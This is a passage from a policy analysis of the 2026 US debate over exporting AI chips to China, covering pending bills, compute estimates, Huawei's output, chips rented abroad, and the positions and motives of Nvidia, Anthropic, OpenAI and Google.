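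For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence of Google's views. Google let ITI oppose the bills on its behalf, which it probably would not have done if it considered them vital to national security. But it may have disliked only one of them, or left the matter to its lobbyists.

Groups outside the industry also supported the bills. In June, FDD Action gathered signatures for a letter asking Congress to include them. In August, according to Semafor, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked the House's Republican leaders to do the same. The White House, also Republican, opposed the bills.

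### The bills in early December 2026

The bills came close to passing because their supporters got them into the Senate's defence bill early. In July 2026, all three were already in the manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed on by the defence bill's leaders, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by the office of Senator Jim Banks. Curi reported that the White House had given technical assistance beforehand. This usually means help with drafting, which an administration may offer even for a bill it still hopes to defeat.

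The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections. Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House answered that it had the strictest export controls in modern history and that Democrats had done nothing when the Biden administration let technology flow abroad. Both accounts were incomplete, because Trump had tightened some controls but had also reopened sales of the H20 and H200. The main chip controls dated from the Biden administration, although it had allowed Nvidia to sell the H20.

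Huang's resignation in November made the bills much harder to oppose. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterwards he opened the hearing with Huang. His committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman.

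At the hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million the year before to lobby against his bill. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked Huang, who said he did not recall the comment. Huang's written statement did not endorse any bill.

Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Faisal. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill, and Bloomberg reported that its text could come out within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. The GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's defence bill before negotiators removed it in December 2025. This time the House leadership supported the bills and Nvidia was in a much worse position to object, but none of the three had become law by 5 December.

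## Whether chip sales protect or weaken the US lead

The sponsors of the three chip bills think that selling chips to China shrinks the American lead in AI. Jensen Huang thinks that refusing to sell them will shrink it more in the long run. Much of their disagreement comes down to three factual questions:

- How much does a shortage of compute hold Chinese labs back?
- How fast can Chinese chipmakers fill the gap?
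- Does buying Nvidia's chips keep China dependent on them?

### How much the shortage matters

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, as reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI used customs records, which are a good guide because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, but alone they would miss chips that Chinese factories make and package in China. Other estimates are similar. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

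The gap seems to be growing, since the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip is a little more than half as powerful as the world average.

In September 2026, the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gave a much smaller gap, with 46 percent of global computing capacity for the United States and 21 percent for China (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures cover all kinds of computing, so they are of little use for comparing AI labs.

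Chinese developers often complain about the shortage of advanced chips. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith said that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly called it a major constraint. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that "money has never been the problem for us". His company may not be typical, since Kyle Chan, a China analyst, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies lack capital as well as compute.

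Executives can have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. Few start-ups turn away paying customers unless they have to. In July 2026 Moonshot, the lab that makes the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

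Still, Chinese models are closer to American ones than the compute gap would suggest. Egan writes that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with a seventh of the compute should be almost two years behind:

log₂ 7 × 8 ≈ 22 months

Wang puts the actual American lead at six to nine months. One reason may be that American companies have more customers and use more of their chips to serve them. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad, and those chips count towards the host countries' totals.

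Distillation also helps Chinese labs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models, partly to make up for missing chips (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). But the Chinese lab Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

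The shortage is therefore real, but so far it has kept Chinese labs months behind rather than years.

### What Huawei can make

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment at four buildings and calculated how much heat it could remove, from which they estimated that the computers inside could use 286 megawatts of power. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with chips it sold about four months before the building opened.

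Three of the buildings were already running. By this method, they held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to about 81,000 H100s. There is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Even the top of that range is far below the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger.

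Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Huang was therefore not wildly wrong when he said in April that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, although he was talking about a single year. But the 910C has only about 0.76 times the performance of an H100:

907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100s

The table compares this with other quantities of compute.

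| Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| H20s that China imported legally before the April 2025 ban | 220,000 |
| H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 |
| All 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

All the 910Cs that Huawei had ever sold would not match one American data centre.

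Huawei cannot easily speed up AI chip production because it needs better chipmaking machines and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Foreign companies make most HBM, and US rules restrict its export to China. Without enough of it, Huawei could not sell more AI chips even if it had plenty of good processors.

According to Feith, the Institute for Progress, which wants tight controls, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States. Anthropic cited a forecast of 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which would still leave Huawei far too small to replace Nvidia.

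Huang's own growth rates suggest how long catching up might take. If Chinese output doubles every year and output elsewhere grows by 25 percent, the smaller of the two gaps in the Institute for Progress's forecast (43 to 1) would close in about eight years, and the larger (111 to 1) in about ten:

log 43 ÷ log 1.6 ≈ 8.0

log 111 ÷ log 1.6 ≈ 10.0

The real wait is likely to be longer, because sales of American AI chips are growing much faster than 25 percent a year. Nvidia's revenue rose by 65 percent in fiscal 2026. A technical breakthrough could shorten the wait. Huawei says that a new design that stacks chips will let it match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre technology by 2031. But this is the company's own forecast for a product five years away, and Huawei would also have to make the chips in large numbers.

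### Nvidia's lost market share

By June 2026, American companies had lost nearly all of China's AI chip market, which they once dominated. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (June 2026) put their share at "exactly zero", a slight exaggeration, since AMD and Nvidia both made some licensed sales in 2025 and 2026.

American chips probably still supplied around half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third, which implies a total of about 2 million H100s' worth. H20s made up another 11 percent, and China also had older Nvidia chips such as the A800 and H800. Huawei's 910Cs came to about a third, counting those sold in early 2026. These shares are rough, since the smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

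US controls explain most of Nvidia's losses up to July 2025. Once Nvidia could get licences that August, the main obstacle was Beijing.

It is harder to say whether Beijing would have rejected the chips without the controls. Brookings thinks the H20 ban taught Chinese officials not to rely on American chips. If so, the controls also indirectly caused the later losses.

But Brookings also describes China protecting a domestic company without any such provocation. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market while a local network, UnionPay, caught up. Chinese shops and customers put up with worse service for years, and Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024. Beijing would probably have wanted a Chinese Nvidia even without the export controls. The controls made that goal more urgent and weakened the position of companies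 like Alibaba and Tencent, which did not want to depend on Huawei because they compete with it in cloud computing.

### Whether sales create dependence

Huang's technology stack argument depends on Chinese developers staying with Nvidia's chips once they buy them. Brookings quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst who has studied Beijing's reasoning, as writing that large purchases of the H200 "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and leave cloud companies with less reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips. If so, Huang is right about what sales would do. But Chinese officials see the same effect and can prevent it by blocking the sales.

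The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in February, before Nvidia had sold many H200s to China. It found that the sales would help Chinese labs train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's plans for its own chips.

Software has also started to move to Chinese chips, as Huang feared. By June 2026 DeepSeek had optimised V4, a model close to the best American ones, for Huawei's Ascend. Other labs still want Nvidia's hardware. Moonshot was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, its next and much larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

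Each chip sold gives China more compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese labs could use Hopper chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost, and the Chinese government could cover part of the difference. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would have given China almost as much compute as all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March.

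Selling China weakened Blackwell chips would make a bigger difference. The Institute for Progress also estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. The higher figure is unrealistic, because no policy has come close to stopping smuggling, and the lower one depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips. Still, the comparison shows why the sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act care so much about Blackwell.

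### Renting chips abroad

Both sides argued mostly about chips that enter China, but Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere complicates both arguments. Companies such as Megaspeed built data centres in South-East Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*).

In June, Brookings considered the scale of this marginal. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand. BIS then began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

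Moonshot kept looking for chips that autumn. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described its approaches to specialised cloud companies in Europe. Bloomberg also reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where Nvidia is not allowed to sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would have covered 256 chips, far too few to train a model like K3.

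There was a case for leaving remote access alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that remote access let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology and gave Washington something to cut off later. The last benefit depends on Washington being willing to cut off access.

The rule on data centres serving Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had built its powers around physical goods, and it was unclear whether the agency could regulate cloud services. The rule partly avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for the rental. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery, so an operator cannot import them for local customers and then rent them to a Chinese lab. Data centres that share work over a network count as a single data centre.

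Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so by early December the rule had not yet forced all of them to stop serving Chinese customers.

A Chinese lab could still rent the equivalent of fewer than about 758 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres, as long as those sites had few other Chinese customers. This compute would be useful for inference but not for a big training run.

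The best evidence of what the rule might do comes from Moonshot, which usually goes about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by The Business Times. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. An extra six months between models is a long delay given that the American lead is only six to nine months.

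These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot may find other chips or get by with fewer. Z.AI says its newer GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two or three trillion. But if Moonshot's forecast is even roughly right, rented chips were significant for at least one of China's best labs. The hourly price of renting a B300 also fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19. This may be a sign that operators were losing Chinese customers, though prices also fall for other reasons.

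Early in November, Nvidia had reportedly introduced its own restriction, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If Moonshot does slow down in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effects of Nvidia's policy from those of the government's.

### If superintelligence is not near

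The case for looser controls can also rest on a forecast about AI. Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, or will level off for a long time. If it is accelerating, they wanted the tightest controls the government could enforce.

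Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepted this framing but reached the opposite conclusion. The February paper argued that a short delay for China would be very valuable if it let the United States reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But if no such breakthrough is coming, a delay achieves little, while American companies lose the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese competitors. Brookings judged that scaling up AI models "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart.

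The logic is reasonable, but the premise of modest progress did not hold up. Frontier models scored under 1 percent on the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it launched the following month. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

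Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near or that more chips caused the progress. Better training methods may explain much of it. But Egan points out that labs also need compute to run the experiments that lead to those methods. By the Brookings article's reasoning, the events of 2026 strengthened the case for controls.

Sullivan and Feldman expected that superintelligence, if achievable, would be hard to copy quickly. Chinese labs stayed only months behind in 2026 even though AI improved very fast, which is a problem for that view. A US lead of only months is worth defending only if those months matter.

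### What is still in dispute

Anthropic's claims about chip quantities have held up best. Huawei cannot come close to replacing Nvidia this decade on any of these estimates, and Chinese labs would use more American chips if they could get them. Anthropic's expectation that compute decides who leads is less well supported, because a sevenfold advantage in compute has given the US such a short lead.

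Huang was right that restrictions would push Chinese developers towards Huawei, and DeepSeek's V4 is a good example. His claim that the United States can now reverse this by selling chips has much less support. Beijing has turned down most of what Washington offered, and it would probably accept more only if it thought the purchases would not delay its own industry.

Informed people can still disagree about whether a few months of American lead now are worth a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. Those who expect AI to transform military power or AI research itself within three years will accept that tradeoff, while those who expect the effects to take decades have more reason to worry about Huawei. People can also disagree about whether the small American lead is an argument against controls or for better ones. If Moonshot and Z.AI fall well behind in 2027 after losing access to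 rented chips, supporters of controls will have their best evidence yet. If the two labs keep up, it will be much harder to argue that loopholes kept the lead so small.

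## What explains the companies' positions

Financial interests fit the positions of Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic on selling chips to China, but they explain those of OpenAI and Google less well. Nvidia and AMD would earn money from the sales and wanted to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wanted the government to block the sales. One would expect this pattern if the national security arguments were mostly a cover for business interests, though informed people can also disagree about the sales on their merits. OpenAI and Google compete with Chinese labs too, but OpenAI wavered and Google said very little.

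### Three explanations

The companies may mean what they say about national security. Dario Amodei expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years, so he has reason to keep chips from China even if that hurts Anthropic. Jensen Huang thinks that the country that uses AI most widely will gain the most from it, and that Huawei is the main danger, so he has reason to sell even if Nvidia doesn't need the revenue. A company acting on such beliefs should keep its position when its investors or the president's policy change, and should sometimes accept a loss for it.

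Business interests could explain the same positions. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, but those sales hurt US labs by strengthening their Chinese rivals, and they may also make the labs wait longer for chips. Cloud companies want to get chips before Chinese buyers do. A lab's interests can also conflict, since one that gets most of its chips from Nvidia has a reason not to antagonize the company.

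Another possible explanation is closeness to the administration. These companies want other things from the government, such as contracts, permits for data centres and protection from state AI laws. If this explanation is right, a company that cares most about those things would agree with the White House on chips, or at least keep quiet when it disagrees, and would change its position when the White House does.

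| Company | Effect of chip sales to China | Dependence on Nvidia | Ties to the administration | Position on China | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | large gain | (is Nvidia) | close; Huang often met Trump | wants to sell | did not ask for sales in December 2026 |
| AMD | smaller gain | none; a competitor | accepted the same terms as Nvidia | wants to sell, rarely campaigns | none known |
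| OpenAI | stronger rivals | very high: supplier, investor and guarantor | close; launched its Stargate project at the White House | strict controls | doubts in August 2025, near silence in mid-2026, reported support for limits in November 2026 |
| Anthropic | stronger rivals | moderate: investor and one of several chip suppliers | poor; disputes with David Sacks and the Pentagon | strict controls | asked for more, but dropped limits on friendly countries |
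| Microsoft | competition for scarce chips | high, though it also designs chips | donor | backed the GAIN AI Act | none known |
| Amazon | competition for scarce chips | moderate; has its own Trainium chips | donor | reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act in private | none known |
| Google | stronger rivals | lower; trains its models on its own TPUs | donor, but also a defendant in federal antitrust cases | "balanced" controls, nothing clear on the H20 or H200 | none known |

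Donations do little to distinguish the companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and OpenAI's Sam Altman personally gave the same amount. OpenAI went further the day after the inauguration, when Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

### An administration that kept moving

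Companies could not easily agree with the administration on chips, because its plans seemed to change quickly. It reportedly paused plans to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. The pause surprised many people in the industry, who had expected tighter controls, according to Fortune (2025). The administration imposed the ban within days.

A company that followed the White House's position through 2025 would have supported the H20 ban in April, opposed it in July and welcomed sales of the much stronger H200 in December. In 2026 the White House gave Congress technical help with the three chip bills but also opposed them. In November of that year the Treasury and the National Security Council backed new limits on remote access, while the rule that allowed H200 licences remained in force.

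Nvidia and Anthropic kept their positions while the government's policy on the H20 changed. In April 2025 the policy was what Anthropic had asked for, and by August it was close to what Nvidia had asked for.

Political closeness therefore can't explain Nvidia's position, but it may help explain the policy the company got, although the dinner did not prevent the April restrictions on the H20. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (July 2026), Elizabeth Warren listed examples of Huang's access, including the dinners at Mar-a-Lago and with the senators and a trip abroad to meet Xi Jinping. Huang had declined her invitation to testify in public the month before. After his resignation, Trump said he had promised Nvidia's board that the government would not investigate Huang, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans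 Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

Unnamed insiders make a more serious allegation about the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls. They claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, leading department investigators to turn to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). The department did not leave Nvidia alone entirely, since it asked the company for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. Even if the insiders are right, their claims concern how officials treated Nvidia and don't explain why the company wanted to sell to China.

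### What lobbying totals can show

Nvidia spent $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The money covered AI, chip design, trade and energy. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million the year before to lobby against his bill, but that was about the company's total for all federal lobbying in 2025.

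By Nvidia's own count and forecast, the H20 ban cost it $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters, roughly 2,000 times its lobbying budget for the year. Recovering even a small part of those sales would have justified spending far more on lobbying, so the budget is a poor measure of how much Nvidia cared.

Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to CNBC figures relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. The issues they reported lobbying on included cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so the totals don't show how much they spent on chip policy.

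Spending kept rising in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, puts the three companies' total at about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas the CNBC figures add up to $4.4 million, so the two counts must differ in what they include. Anthropic wanted more chip regulation and spent more than Nvidia in the spring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and is quoted by POGO, is therefore wrong, at least on chips, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

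Trade associations also lobby, and their spending does not appear in their members' totals. On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had helped direct the association's nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Unnamed sources said that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. He testified to Congress behind closed doors the day after the article appeared, according to Bowell's *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*.

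The $10.5 million probably covers several years, or more than the association's reported lobbying. The Revolving Door Project puts the association's own federal lobbying at $1.82 million in 2025, so $10.5 million would pay for almost six years at that rate. The association also represents many other companies that sell to China, so it would have opposed some controls even without pressure from Nvidia.

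Nvidia states in a policy document that belonging to a trade association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions. This is fair as a general rule, but if Teter, Nvidia's chief lawyer, helped direct the association's lobbying on China, it is reasonable to treat that lobbying as partly Nvidia's own.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's beliefs and interests both lead it to make the same request, so its consistency doesn't show which matters more. Huang held about 3.61 percent of a company worth roughly $4 trillion when he resigned, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). That stake was worth about $144 billion, so a 1 percent rise in the share price would have made him $1.4 billion richer. He may fully believe his argument about Huawei, but he would have had good reason to make it even if he didn't.

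His judgements about risk also tend to favour sales. He has dismissed worries about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia's chips as overblown, but The New York Times reported in June 2026 that the military had been openly seeking those chips since 2019 (both cited by Talking Points Memo). He also claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. These statements form a pattern, though honest optimism could also explain it.

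Given Huang's warnings about Huawei, it is odd that Nvidia let its trade association oppose the MATCH Act. Nvidia may have wanted to avoid angering Beijing or breaking with the association's other members. Supporting the bill would have done little to prove that Huang meant his warnings, since weakening Huawei also helps Nvidia's business.

Nvidia's retreat at the end of 2026 shows the effect of politics more clearly. After Huang resigned, the company stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and in his written testimony the following month he did not ask for permission to sell there. Nvidia had become much more vulnerable in Washington, while Huawei was as dangerous as before. Nvidia gave up few sales by retreating because Beijing was already blocking most of the chips, so it is hard to know whether the company would have left a market that was open to it.

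AMD's conduct fits a business motive well, since the company had less at stake than Nvidia and made less effort to influence the policy. If Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had sincerely believed that America needed to sell chips to China, she would have had a reason to say so more often.

### Nvidia's money in the labs

Nvidia sells chips to the labs and also invests in them. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google, which compete with both Nvidia and Microsoft, already owned stakes in Anthropic.

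OpenAI's ties to Nvidia are much larger. Stan reports that Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August, Nvidia agreed to be the only chip supplier at an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. Nvidia will pay on the guarantee only if something goes wrong, but $105 billion is close to its revenue for a quarter, and few other companies could have offered that much.

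Based on the amounts alone, one would expect OpenAI to be more careful than Anthropic about offending Nvidia. Anthropic also has alternatives to Nvidia's chips, since it runs its models on Amazon's and Google's as well.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has business reasons to want strict controls. Chinese labs with fewer chips would be weaker competitors, and fewer sales to China might leave more memory and factory capacity for American buyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) notes that supporters of the GAIN AI Act, which Anthropic backed, argued openly that it would ease shortages in the US.

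Timing adds to the suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American labs are stressing AI's dangers while cheap open models from China are taking some of their business. He is writing about safety laws, but the point applies even more directly to chip controls, which hurt the Chinese labs themselves.

Anthropic, though, took its position before Chinese models were much of a threat to its sales. In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, Amodei proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The commercial incentive has grown since then and may help explain why Anthropic began to call distillation espionage, but it can hardly be the origin of the position.

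Anthropic also kept to its position after Nvidia's investment gave it a reason to go quiet. Two weeks after Nvidia announced the investment, Tarun Chhabra asked the Senate to support refusing H200 sales. In January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The best evidence that Anthropic had motives beyond business is that it could have left the lobbying to others. Chip controls help every American lab that competes with Chinese ones, whether or not it lobbied for them, but the company that campaigns for them faces the anger of Nvidia and the White House alone. A lab that cared only about profit would have been tempted to stay quiet and hope that someone else campaigned, which is roughly what Google, Meta and xAI did.

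Campaigning may help Anthropic's business by supporting its image as the responsible AI company, which may help it recruit researchers and win over members of Congress who distrust China. But if a good image counts as a business interest, almost any principled act would serve one, and the business explanation could not be disproved.

Anthropic's ban on customers with Chinese owners also cost it revenue, in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars by its own estimate. In October 2025 Amodei said the company's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so even a $300 million loss would have been about 4 percent of it. The ban also made it harder for Chinese companies to train competing models on Claude's answers.

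The diffusion rule is a better test of Anthropic's motives, because much of it had little direct effect on Chinese rivals. Limits on chips for Poland or India could weaken DeepSeek only by closing routes for smuggling and remote access, and they restricted Amazon and Google, whose clouds Anthropic depended on. Anthropic still supported the rule. By 2026 it no longer asked for limits on friendly countries, either because it had changed its mind or because it saw that the Trump administration would never bring them back.

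### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies getting the government to write rules that serve them rather than the public. He was responding on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, described his fears of AI. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he thought were harming start-ups.

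Amodei replied a week later. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, including much of its AI Action Plan, and that it had a contract with the Defense Department. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had given up revenue for national security, he added, by banning customers with Chinese owners.

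This was a good answer about start-ups, because a law meant to crush small companies would be unlikely to exempt them. It was a weaker answer to the wider suspicion that Anthropic's fears and interests coincide, because a large company can benefit from rules it sincerely believes in.

Sacks's accusation concerned state safety laws, which apply to American companies, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives on chip exports. Chip controls apply mainly to Chinese buyers, and a small American lab that competes with DeepSeek benefits from them just as Anthropic does. An American start-up building on a cheap Chinese model could lose, but Sacks did not make that argument. He was also not a neutral judge of Anthropic's motives on exports, because he had publicly defended the H20 sales that Anthropic opposed.

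### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was much more damaging to the company than the administration's criticism. The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not about Anthropic's opposition to the president on chips. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

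The order of events also counts against the chip explanation. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, the same month the company objected to the renewed H20 sales. Anthropic also criticised the H200 decision that December. If officials had wanted to punish the company for its views on chips, they could have done so long before the argument over military use. Microsoft publicly supported a chip bill that the White House opposed, and the Pentagon did not treat Microsoft as a risk.

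The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A month later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

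The California ruling leaves some room for doubt. Officials who retaliate against a company for speaking about one subject may also resent what it says about another, and Anthropic's views on chips can't have made them more willing to compromise. Even if the dispute had nothing to do with chips, other companies may have seen the Pentagon's blacklisting of an American AI lab as a new reason to avoid disagreements with the president.

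### OpenAI

OpenAI is the most useful case because its position changed while its rivalry with Chinese labs stayed the same. The table lists its statements alongside the two things most likely to have influenced them.

| Date | OpenAI | The administration | OpenAI's ties to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | asked for strict controls on China | still allowed H20 sales | large customer |
| August 2025 | Altman doubted that the controls worked | had just reopened H20 sales | large customer |
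| June 2026 | one line on export controls, without naming China | was licensing H200 sales | $30 billion investment completed |
| October 2026 | congressional aides complained of its silence | opposed the three bills | Ohio guarantee added |
| November 2026 | reportedly backed Congress's effort | had not endorsed the bills | no known change |

The timing of Altman's doubts about export controls, in August 2025, fits a political motive slightly better than it fits OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia. Trump had reversed the H20 ban a few weeks earlier, while Nvidia did not announce its plan to invest in OpenAI until September. But the companies may already have been negotiating, and OpenAI needed Nvidia's chips long before the investment. Altman may also have meant what he said, since many people with no stake in Nvidia doubt that the controls work.

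OpenAI's silence in mid-2026 doesn't show whether Nvidia's influence or the president's mattered, because both had grown stronger by then. Nvidia was OpenAI's investor as well as its supplier, and the president was licensing the sales that OpenAI would have had to criticise. The lobbyist who said that OpenAI "got the message" named the president, but Stan's article also describes the Nvidia deals as a possible reason.

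The events of November 2026 separate the two explanations better. OpenAI still needed Nvidia's chips, investment and guarantee, but the politics in Washington had changed. Huang resigned on 12 November (PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026)), and Seyfferth relayed the news of OpenAI's support for Congress within hours. If OpenAI had been quiet mainly because it depended on Nvidia, it should have stayed quiet. However, Nvidia may suddenly have been too weak to punish a customer, and may have needed OpenAI's orders as much as OpenAI needed its chips.

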